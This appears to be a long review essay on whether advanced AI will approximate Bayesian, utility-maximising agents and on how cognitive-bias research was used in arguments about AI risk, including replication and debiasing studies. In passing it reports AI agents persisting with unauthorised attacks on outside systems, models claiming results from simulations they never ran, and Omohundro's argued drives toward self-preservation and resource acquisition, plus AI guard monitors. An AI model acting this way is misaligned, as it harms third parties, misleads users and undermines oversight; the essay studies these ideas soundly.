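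The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, checked the claim. Two or three frames do reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly, the shift in its markings suggests that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame can show that it is speeding up. After that, each new frame adds less than the one before.

None of the frames shows that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate and don't visibly move together, which an observer who doesn't know about the Earth would see as evidence against attraction. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, titotal puts the force between them at about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The post understates the resulting acceleration by a factor of ten, but even at the correct value each apple would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds,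 which no webcam could detect. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance shielded from draughts to measure such a force.

The frames also fit many other explanations. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship explanation slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument, since Einstein started from the thought that gravity and acceleration feel the same. But Einstein also had special relativity, which rests on facts about light that a falling apple doesn't show. titotal ends by revealing that the apple and grass in the post's illustrations are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

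They partly disagree about what counts as considering a hypothesis, as titotal acknowledges. Solomonoff's formula gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame arrives, so in that sense the superintelligence considers general relativity from the start. To gain on a rival theory, general relativity has to predict something the rival gets wrong. "Things near the ground speed up at a constant rate" is a much shorter theory and predicts the same frames. If general relativity takes 500 bits more to write down, the shorter theory starts out 2^500 times as probable and stays that far ahead until some observation separates them. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, but few of them bear on that choice. A real AI would have far more than three frames, so this result is little comfort to anyone worried about AI, as titotal concedes.

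### The argument for coherent goals

People also expected advanced AI to have coherent goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI able to improve itself would rewrite itself to maximise expected utility, the average value it places on an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It would then try to protect its goals from change, keep itself running and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. His argument made the Bayesian ideal part of the case that AI is dangerous.

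He expected an AI to maximise expected utility because he thought anything else would leave it open to a "money pump". For example, an agent might prefer a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If it starts with an apple and pays a trader a penny for each swap, after three swaps it has the same apple and is three pennies poorer, and the trader can start again.

The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructed the argument. It relies on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that an agent acts as if maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

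- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that offers A to an otherwise identical gamble that offers B.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.

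The argument then needs three premises. The first is that an agent that breaks any of these axioms will accept some series of trades certain to leave it worse off. The second is that advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way. The third is that knowing an AI maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The claim that an agent can be exploited if it violates the axioms of expected utility theory fails for the continuity axiom. Bales describes an AI that violates continuity because it regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, so it will pay a penny to remove even a tiny chance of it. Paying might be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee the AI a net loss.

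Completeness is a more serious problem. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the theorems that AI safety writers had cited for the claim that an agent will throw away things it values unless it maximises expected utility. He found that none of them states this. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern don't mention exploitation. The Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain only an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, also often cited, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

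Thornley shows how completeness can fail by imagining a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were simply indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, so they must have what he calls a preferential gap. A trader might try to exploit this gap by getting the owner of the egg and the dollar to swap both for the album, then the album for the egg alone, which would leave the owner a dollar poorer. But the owner's preferences don't require these swaps. The owner can keep the gap and avoid the loss by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down.

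Defenders of coherence arguments replied that "coherence theorem" had always been a loose name for results showing that if an agent avoids defeating its own purposes in one particular way, it has one particular kind of consistency. This is a fair defence of the name, but the argument about AI needs the specific conclusion that the agent maximises expected utility, and no such result reaches that conclusion without assuming completeness. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is merely to model an AI's behaviour, though he doesn't develop the point.

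Bales expects advanced AI to resemble the ideal Bayesian agent mainly in situations where exploitation is a practical risk. He points out that companies face fierce competition, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Nobody seems to get rich by exploiting such cycles. To do so, someone would have to know about the cycle and be able to offer the right trades, and a swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying. Removing every inconsistency from an AI would also take computing power and design effort that could have made it better at something else, such as understanding financial markets.

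A perfect utility maximiser could do anything, depending on what it values. An agent that chooses a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two is maximising utility if those are what it values most at those times. To predict an AI's behaviour, one has to know roughly what it values, and Bales suggests that this knowledge may then be more useful than the theory. An AI that wants to win as many games of chess as possible, anywhere and for all time, has much more reason to acquire resources than one that wants to win a single game this afternoon.

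AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the problem of empty predictions in 2018. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied with the weaker thesis that coherence arguments describe a pressure on AI systems to consistently favour certain outcomes. Bales's analysis is compatible with such a pressure, but a theorem can't show how strong it is.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

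The most capable AI systems so far are language models, which engineers first train to predict text and then adjust with reinforcement learning. Engineers do not give them a utility function or a prior over programs, but researchers can now test whether the models have come to resemble the ideal Bayesian agent anyway.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x, and predicts how often a model will choose x over y:

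P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured against the spreads, into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula fitted larger models better. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the apple, banana and carrot, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

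Some of the rankings were disturbing. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, though its answers to direct questions may contradict this.

This is better evidence for coherence than the theorems provided, but the method can't detect a preferential gap. A model that must answer "A" or "B" will produce some ratio of answers even if it has no preference, and a ratio near 50:50 could mean either indifference or a gap. Telling them apart would require adding the equivalent of Thornley's dollar to one option. A model that always chose the first option would also get 50:50 once the two orders were averaged. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes axioms that include a direct check for this, which is that two labels for the same option should get the same probability.

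These rankings matter for AI safety mainly if they influence something besides the answers to such questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the measurement on seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the work won a competition. That outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

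Work that models did for an outcome they preferred won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since a model's work won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman plainly told it to try hard. Models also did worse work when promised funding for something harmful. So these models can vary the quality of their work, but their measured preferences don't seem to make them do so. The experiment covers only effort on short writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and what they refused to do.

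### Consistent errors and random ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured coherence by analyzing models' errors. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into squared bias and variance. If the right answer is C, the error is all bias when a model answers B every time, but much of it is variance when the answers vary among A, B and D. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. If a machine competently pursued the wrong goal, most of its error should be bias.

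The longer the models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors were. This held even among answers to the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Size had a mixed effect, and in one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards a target. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

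Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which makes this conclusion less secure. Suppose a small model has 30 units of error from bias and 10 from variance, while a large one has 4 and 6. Incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, although the large model has less error of both kinds. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers accept that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective. All the frontier models they tested date from 2025. In 2026, AI agents kept up unauthorised attacks on outside computer systems in several incidents, which suggests that a machine can be erratic on average and still persist with a harmful plan.

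### Do they update like Bayesians?

In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal apply the Dutch book argument to language models. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting at least a certain rating, and looked for sets of bets that were sure to lose. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found such bets in over half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 when they asked all the questions in one chat. The models can evidently make their probabilities consistent within a chat, but they don't keep a stable set of credences across chats.

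Filbry and colleagues also invented families of proteins and simulated experiments for telling them apart, so that no model could have memorised the answers. They told each model the prior, how the hidden traits of each family varied, and how the results of each experiment depended on those traits. The model had to work out how likely each result was for each family and then state its posterior, which the researchers compared with the correct one. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the true family at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. When models could reason first, the best matched the ideal reasoner. In a harder version, where no exact formula gives those likelihoods, models worked out that they needed a simulation but then reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal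 once it could write and run code.

Language models now seem able to do Bayesian arithmetic. But in the protein experiments, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, the prior and a full description of how each hypothesis produces evidence. People usually lack these when they argue about something new.

Developers can also train models directly in Bayesian updating. Linlu Qiu and colleagues had language models learn from a Bayesian assistant that recommends flights. The assistant starts with probabilities for what a traveller might care about and updates them after each choice the traveller makes. The models learned to imitate its guesses, including early ones that were wrong because it had seen so few choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses the same task to study the models' beliefs after each round. Here Bayesian behaviour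 comes from deliberately chosen training data, whereas the early argument was that it would emerge from general competence.

### The ideal as a theory and as a design

Some researchers still think the early picture was broadly right. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation announced in July 2026, holds that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It wants to find dangers and remedies in the mathematical model and then test them on real systems. Its founders admit that the claim needs more rigour. They don't yet know how to model an agent that reasons about itself, or how limited computing power affects the preference for simple hypotheses. One founder takes what he calls a "modest stance", in which AIXI is just the simplest model rich enough to contain the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

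A commenter on the announcement found it mathematically plausible that one can define a series of ever better agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems companies actually build form such a series. AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward to signal what they want, mostly on short tasks where they can judge the result, and would drop a training method that stopped conveying it. AIXI Labs told other commenters that language models are the best known approximation to AIXI. This is easiest to defend for prediction, since learning to predict text well amounts to finding a compact description of it, which Solomonoff's method does perfectly. The experiments with essays and grant abstracts suggest that at least the models tested do not resemble AIXI in their goals.

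In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would predict like an ideal Bayesian but have no goals of its own. One component would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In effect, this keeps AIXI's method of prediction, which came from Solomonoff, and drops the pursuit of reward that Hutter added. Such a system could help scientists. It could also check another AI's plans before they were carried out, estimating the probability of serious harm and blocking any plan for which it was too high.

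Averaging across theories can understate a danger. Suppose a plan has a 0.1% chance of disaster under a theory with a posterior of 70%, and a 5% chance under another with a posterior of 30%. The average is about 1.6%, but if the less likely theory is true, the risk is about three times as high. In earlier work, Bengio, Michael Cohen and others therefore considered a guard that relies on the most pessimistic theory still reasonably plausible. AIXI Labs also names Cohen's research on cautious versions of AIXI as its main inspiration.

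Treating the ideal as a design no longer requires predicting that all powerful AI will end up Bayesian, since engineers would build the system that way on purpose. They would still have to approximate a calculation that nobody can do exactly, and make sure that a system trained to answer questions doesn't acquire goals. The guard's estimates would matter most for plans unlike anything in its data, but those estimates depend heavily on the prior and nobody can check them in advance.

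## Bias research and its use in arguments about AI risk

Early writers on AI safety used the Bayesian ideal to think about machines and bias research to think about the people who would have to judge the danger. Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* collected decades of this research and argued that the same errors distort how people think about human extinction. How much of his argument survives depends on what the experimenters did and how well their results have held up.

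### Four experiments

The Linda problem is the best-known example. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Judging a conjunction more likely than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The experimenters then tried "increasingly desperate" changes to make people notice the mistake. When they changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the conjunction as more likely. When students could choose which statement to bet on for $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

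Tversky and Kahneman thought people were answering the question about probability by judging how closely Linda resembled a typical feminist bank teller. When they had other students rank the statements by resemblance alone, the order was almost identical.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom worked as analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so participants rated the more specific event over three times as likely.

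Each forecaster saw only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and a single added detail was enough to produce a higher one.

People judge how common something is by its *availability*, or how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place, but the median answer was 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place. Availability also affects judgments of danger. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when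 disease killed about 16 times as many. A later study found that such errors closely followed how often two newspapers reported each cause of death.

In a 1974 experiment on *anchoring*, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the number was 10 and 45% when it was 65. (Yudkowsky gives the lower number as 15 rather than the original paper's 10.) Paying people for accurate answers did not change the effect.

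*Scope neglect* means caring about a problem without much regard to its size. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how large a tax increase they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. People are slightly more sensitive to scale when human lives are at stake. In another study, when the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water was 600 times higher, people would pay four times as much to remove it.

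### From the laboratory to extinction

Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people who judge likelihood by the examples they can recall will tend to think one unlikely. Yudkowsky supports this with research on flood plains, where people treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst possible. When dams stop the small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage rises. A society that has dealt with its minor hazards may therefore be badly prepared for a major one.

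He concluded from the conjunction fallacy that people prepare for the wrong dangers. Business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights and $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. Similarly, people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese attack with nanotechnology than for a defence that would work against any attacker.

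Detailed reassurances have the same fault. "This is safe because of A, B, C, D and E" sounds stronger with each item, but if safety requires all five, each item is another thing that can go wrong. Extinction needs only one of many possible causes, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. For seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance, it is about 52%.

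Research on anchoring led Yudkowsky to suspect that films do more harm than people realise. If a number on a wheel can shift an estimate, a two-hour film presumably can too. Journalists writing about AI kept mentioning *The Terminator*, and he thought they treated the story as something that had happened once and might happen again. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence". The claim about films has less experimental support than his other claims, since the wheel experiment tested the effect of a number rather than a set of ideas.

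Yudkowsky also used research on the *affect heuristic*, the habit of judging something by an overall good or bad feeling about it. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that telling people about a technology's benefits made them think it less risky, even when the information had nothing to do with risk. Yudkowsky recognised this in himself. He had expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and had worried about it least. After studying the details, he still expected the benefits, but his worries had reversed.

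Research on scope neglect and bystanders offered reasons why people who accept that a danger exists might still do nothing. A rise from ten million possible deaths to a hundred million doesn't make anyone ten times as determined to prevent them. In a famous experiment in which smoke seeped into a room, 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored it. People who wonder why nobody is doing anything about a risk to humanity may likewise be holding back because the others seem calm.

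Yudkowsky also thought that people move extinction into a "separate magisterium", a realm of myth and fiction where ordinary standards no longer apply. His example was someone who would never hurt a child but says that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. This claim doesn't come from the experiments, and he admitted that it was only an anecdotal observation.

In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed about 2,500 people. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its extinction, but they didn't regard it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. Apparently they concentrated on the immediate deaths and suffering and tended to overlook the long future that extinction would also prevent. These results mostly point against Yudkowsky's fear that people would forget the deaths and suffering.

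### Does bias explain why so few people worried?

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if a certain risk to humanity was real, more people weren't doing something about it. He answered with a list of biases. He didn't list the possibility that some people had examined the argument and found it weak, which is reasonable, because he was asked to suppose the risk was real. But a reader who forgets that supposition can easily treat the list as evidence that the risk is real.

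Suppose bias is so strong that 90% of people would be unconcerned about AI if it were dangerous, and 95% would be if it were safe. Learning that someone is unconcerned should then barely change one's estimate of the risk, since that attitude is almost equally likely in both cases. If Yudkowsky is right about bias, public calm is poor evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either, so a case for danger needs an argument about AI itself.

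The psychologists could also check their participants' answers, using logic for the Linda problem and death records for judgments about which causes kill the most people. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so calling low concern a bias assumes that the risk is high, which is the point in dispute. Scope neglect is even weaker support for the charge, because it concerns how much people care about an outcome and can't show that they underestimate its probability.

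The same research also gives reasons to distrust people who are worried about AI. When a story has an AI conceal its aims, copy itself onto other computers and then design a weapon, each step makes the story more gripping but less probable. Yudkowsky saw this danger in predictions about technology generally. In his blog post *Burdensome Details*, he interrupts a futurist's account of a coming arms race to ask how anyone could know that China would start it. A similar question applies to the details of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 that describes several years of AI development almost month by month.

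Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could badly mislead anyone who used them to estimate probabilities.

Other biases can also raise concern. A film about killer robots may make AI risk seem silly to one viewer and real to another. Yudkowsky's own story *That Alien Message*, in which humanity outwits its slower creators, uses fiction to teach readers what to expect from a superintelligence. Someone who hears an admired colleague put the chance of disaster at 50% has an anchor before forming an opinion. Someone who dislikes the companies building AI may both underrate its benefits and overrate its risks.

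Yudkowsky could answer that disasters have many possible causes, and only one has to occur for the worry to be justified. This argument works well for extinction in general but less well for AI alone. There may be dozens of ways for a hostile superintelligence to defeat humanity, but all of them require that someone builds it and fails to control it, and listing more ways does not make those shared assumptions more likely.

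He also applied the criticism to himself. He had once said there was a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, this seemed to him "complete gibberish", and he could no longer say where he had got the numbers.

### Knowledge of bias as ammunition

Yudkowsky repeatedly warns in the chapter that its contents are dangerous. He cites experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who showed students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students with strong views spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and moved further towards the side they already favoured. Politically knowledgeable students did this more because they had more objections available. Learning about biases gives a reader many more objections. Yudkowsky wrote that if he looked for errors only in other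 people's arguments, each error he learned to detect would make him "that much stupider".

He therefore refused to tell people about research on overconfidence until he had told them about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. He also advised anyone tempted to diagnose an opponent's biases to refute the opponent's factual errors first. He asked, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" By this standard, his own list of reasons why the public does not act is useful only after the argument that the risk is real has succeeded.

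Later research has weakened one of these findings. When Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated this kind of experiment with much larger samples, on gun control and other subjects, people on both sides generally moved a little in the direction of the evidence they had read. The backlash that Taber and Lodge reported seems to be rare. Selective criticism can do damage without a backlash, and some readers did use the research as Yudkowsky feared. The blog post *the bias bias* describes its writer's obsession with behavioural economics and the rationalist blogs from about 2012 to 2018. The writer recalls taking up the subject as a new way to feel superior to other people, and being struck, after Kahneman died in 2024, by how little impact the subject had had.

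### Gigerenzer's objections

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1990s that many supposed biases are sensible behaviour judged by the wrong standard. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) proposed that people who get the Linda problem "wrong" are interpreting the question intelligently. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or credible. Listeners also assume that speakers say things for a reason, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so they conclude that the question is about what fits the description.

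In one study, 15 of 18 students in Munich broke the conjunction rule by choosing the conjunction over one of its parts. The students then had to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't speak German well. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who had broken the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The study was very small, and the students may have explained the word in a way that justified their earlier answers. It does show that psychologists can't assume people understand the question as intended.

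The wording of a question affects how many people commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had suffered one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error, and 11% did when they also had to estimate how many men were over 55. This frequency format, which uses counts instead of percentages, also makes the mammogram problem easier.

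Tversky and Kahneman thought the improvement came from imagining individual men, which lets people see that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought it came from the phrase "how many", which has only a mathematical meaning. But "what percentage" is mathematical too, and most students got that version wrong. Ambiguity also doesn't explain an experiment in which students bet on sequences of rolls of a coloured die for a real $25 prize. The instructions never mentioned probability, and 65% of the students chose a sequence that could occur only if another one on the list also occurred. The conjunction fallacy looks like a real error, though Linda's description probably makes it seem more common than it is.

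Gigerenzer has a broader objection, which matters more for AI. In *The rationality wars* (2024), a frankly partisan history of the dispute, he points out that Savage thought his theory applied only to "small worlds", where one knows every possible outcome in advance. Even launching a new product doesn't meet that condition. Outside small worlds, Gigerenzer prefers *ecological rationality*, which judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in a particular environment. Thorstad's defence of rules of thumb rests on a similar idea.

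The arrival of advanced AI is very far from a small world. If Gigerenzer is right, a person who declines to think about it in probabilities isn't necessarily biased. That undermines the accusation that people unconcerned about AI risk are irrational, but it doesn't support their view, because nobody knows which rules of thumb work in an environment that doesn't exist yet.

Gigerenzer (2018) also doubts that the biases do much damage. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* reviewed the literature and found little evidence that they harm people's health, wealth or happiness. This finding concerns everyday life, where people get feedback and can correct themselves. Yudkowsky was worried about mistakes that nobody survives to learn from, so it is only mildly reassuring.

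### What has replicated

In the chapter, Yudkowsky assured sceptical readers that researchers had already tested the obvious alternative explanations and found the results robust. He was right about anchoring. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated thirteen psychological effects with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples, and all four of its anchoring questions produced larger effects than the original research. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found the conjunction fallacy in 83% of their own students and disputed only how to interpret it.

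One of the founding demonstrations of availability has held up less well. The chapter opens its discussion of availability with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people wrongly think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. Gigerenzer reports that he and his colleagues found no systematic bias of this kind when they repeated the study in 1998, and he knows of no other attempt to repeat it. His stake in the dispute is a reason for caution. Another problem with the study is that it's hard to say which letters people should find easy to recall. The experiment with words ending in "ing" avoids this problem because logic alone rules out the answers people gave.

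The worst failures were in social priming, research claiming that slight cues change people's behaviour without their knowledge. In its most famous experiment, students who had sorted words associated with old age walked away from the laboratory more slowly. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues couldn't reproduce this in 2012. The two effects that failed outright in the Many Labs project were also priming effects. One was that seeing an American flag influences people's political opinions, and the other was that seeing money influences their support for the existing social system.

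Kahneman devoted several pages of his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to priming and told readers they had to believe the findings. After priming studies began failing to replicate, he wrote an open letter urging priming researchers to end their "defiant denial" and check one another's results. In 2017 he admitted that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants. The mistake was especially embarrassing for him because he and Tversky had written in 1971 about how readily scientists trust small samples.

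Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rely on the walking experiment, but the chapter claims that almost any information can "contaminate" a judgment. One of its examples is a study in which a sign reading "Limit 12 per customer" led shoppers to buy more soup. Cornell University found the lead researcher, Brian Wansink, guilty of academic misconduct in 2018, so the study's result warrants caution. The claim that films distort expectations about AI depends on this broader kind of contamination, which makes it less secure than the claim that numbers anchor people's estimates of other numbers.

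### Can people learn to be less biased?

Telling people about a bias is rarely enough to correct it. In an experiment based on a real legal case, participants had to decide whether a city had been negligent in failing to prevent a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% would have found it negligent, compared with 57% of those who also knew that the flood had happened. Participants in a third group knew about the flood but were explicitly warned not to let hindsight affect them, and 56% of them found the city negligent. Instructions to ignore an anchor have had about as little effect.

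Rewording a question often reduces bias more than trying to change how people reason, as in the health survey. This is harder with AI risk. One can ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI causes a catastrophe, but nobody can count those futures, so the question only restates a probability.

Training has also had some success in reducing bias. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people either play a computer game about several biases, with practice and personal feedback, or watch an instructional video. The game reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by at least 19% at both times. These are large effects for a single session, but participants knew they were in a study of judgment, and the tests closely followed the training.

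In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether similar training had a more practical benefit. They trained 290 graduate students, some before and some after the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students didn't know that the case was connected to the training. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the worse option, which people tend to reach by looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. This is encouraging, but the exercise still had a better answer for the students to find. In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling and colleagues found only about a dozen studies that had tested whether the effects of training lasted at least two weeks or carried over to other tasks. They judged this too little evidence to show that training improves decisions in real life.

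The rationalist community ran its own study, *2015 Longitudinal Study*, in which Keys surveyed people shortly before they attended a four-day CFAR workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was about 27. They reported being happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work. The largest gain, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how often they said they planned projects, anticipated obstacles and finished what they started. Their incomes and working hours didn't change.

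The study had no control group, because creating one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. Some participants may have signed up at a low point and recovered without any help. Keys thought this was unlikely to explain much, partly because CFAR's staff guessed that people tended to arrive at a relatively high point. Most of the measures were also self-reported. The workshop teaches that people should anticipate obstacles, so graduates know which answer is the good one, and Keys advised giving the result on anticipating obstacles less weight.

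The survey also tested calibration, anchoring, the effects of how a choice is worded, and reasoning through alternatives. Keys found no clear improvement on any of these a year later. To prevent practice effects, Keys had given each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, which left too few answers to detect a modest improvement. The first three tests had too few answers to show even whether participants had the bias, so they can't show whether the workshop reduced it. The fourth was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, who looks at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Before the workshop, 34% answered correctly, compared with 43% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

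## Distrust of intuition and the postrationalist revision

Many readers of the bias research concluded that when a calculation and a feeling disagree, they should check the calculation and, if it holds up, distrust the feeling. Yudkowsky gave this rule its slogan, "shut up and multiply", though he meant it for a narrower range of cases than the slogan suggests. Later, some people who had learned the rule came to treat gut feelings as a source of information as well as error.

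### Shut up and multiply

In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky imagines a choice between two rescue plans. The first saves 400 people for certain. The second has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first plan, and he thinks this is foolish because the second saves 450 people on average. He then describes the same plans by how many people would die. Under the first, 100 people die for certain. Under the second, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. Now most people prefer the second plan. Since the plans haven't changed, at least one of the two preferences is wrong.

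In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), Yudkowsky separates feelings about where to go from feelings about how to get there. The wish that other people should live concerns where to go, and no arithmetic could supply it. He writes that removing all of someone's intuitions would leave a rock, not a perfect philosopher. He considers feelings about how to get there much less reliable. He cites an Israeli experiment in which people gave far more to help one sick child than to help a group of eight, although the target sum was the same. He thinks this happens because a single child arouses more emotion and the brain fails to multiply the emotion by eight, not because children lose value in groups.

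He also argues from repeated choices. Someone who spends $20 on each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece will save 25,000 people. If a single $100 effort could have saved 50,000, anyone who wants more people to live has a reason to choose by the total number of lives saved.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the essay objected that Yudkowsky just has two intuitions, one for warm feelings and one for mathematical proportion, and uses the slogan to say which is stronger. Yudkowsky would accept part of this, since he says intuitions are all there is to argue from. The rescue plans show more than a difference in taste, because nobody can defend both answers. But consistency alone doesn't favour the gamble, since a cautious person could choose the certain 400 under both descriptions by caring less about the 500th life saved than about the first. Yudkowsky rules this out with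 a separate moral premise, that the worth of one life doesn't depend on how many others there are.

Yudkowsky also made exceptions. He would rather that people, not unconscious programs, compose music, so that somebody has the joy of composing. In that case, he cares "about the journey". In 2007 he described a stranger who threatens to harm an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. The stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts, so multiplying the harm by its probability seems to favour paying. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his understanding of rationality than pay. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he warned that human brains evolved to find excellent reasons for seizing power on everyone's behalf, so people who calculate that they should seize power should suspect the calculation.

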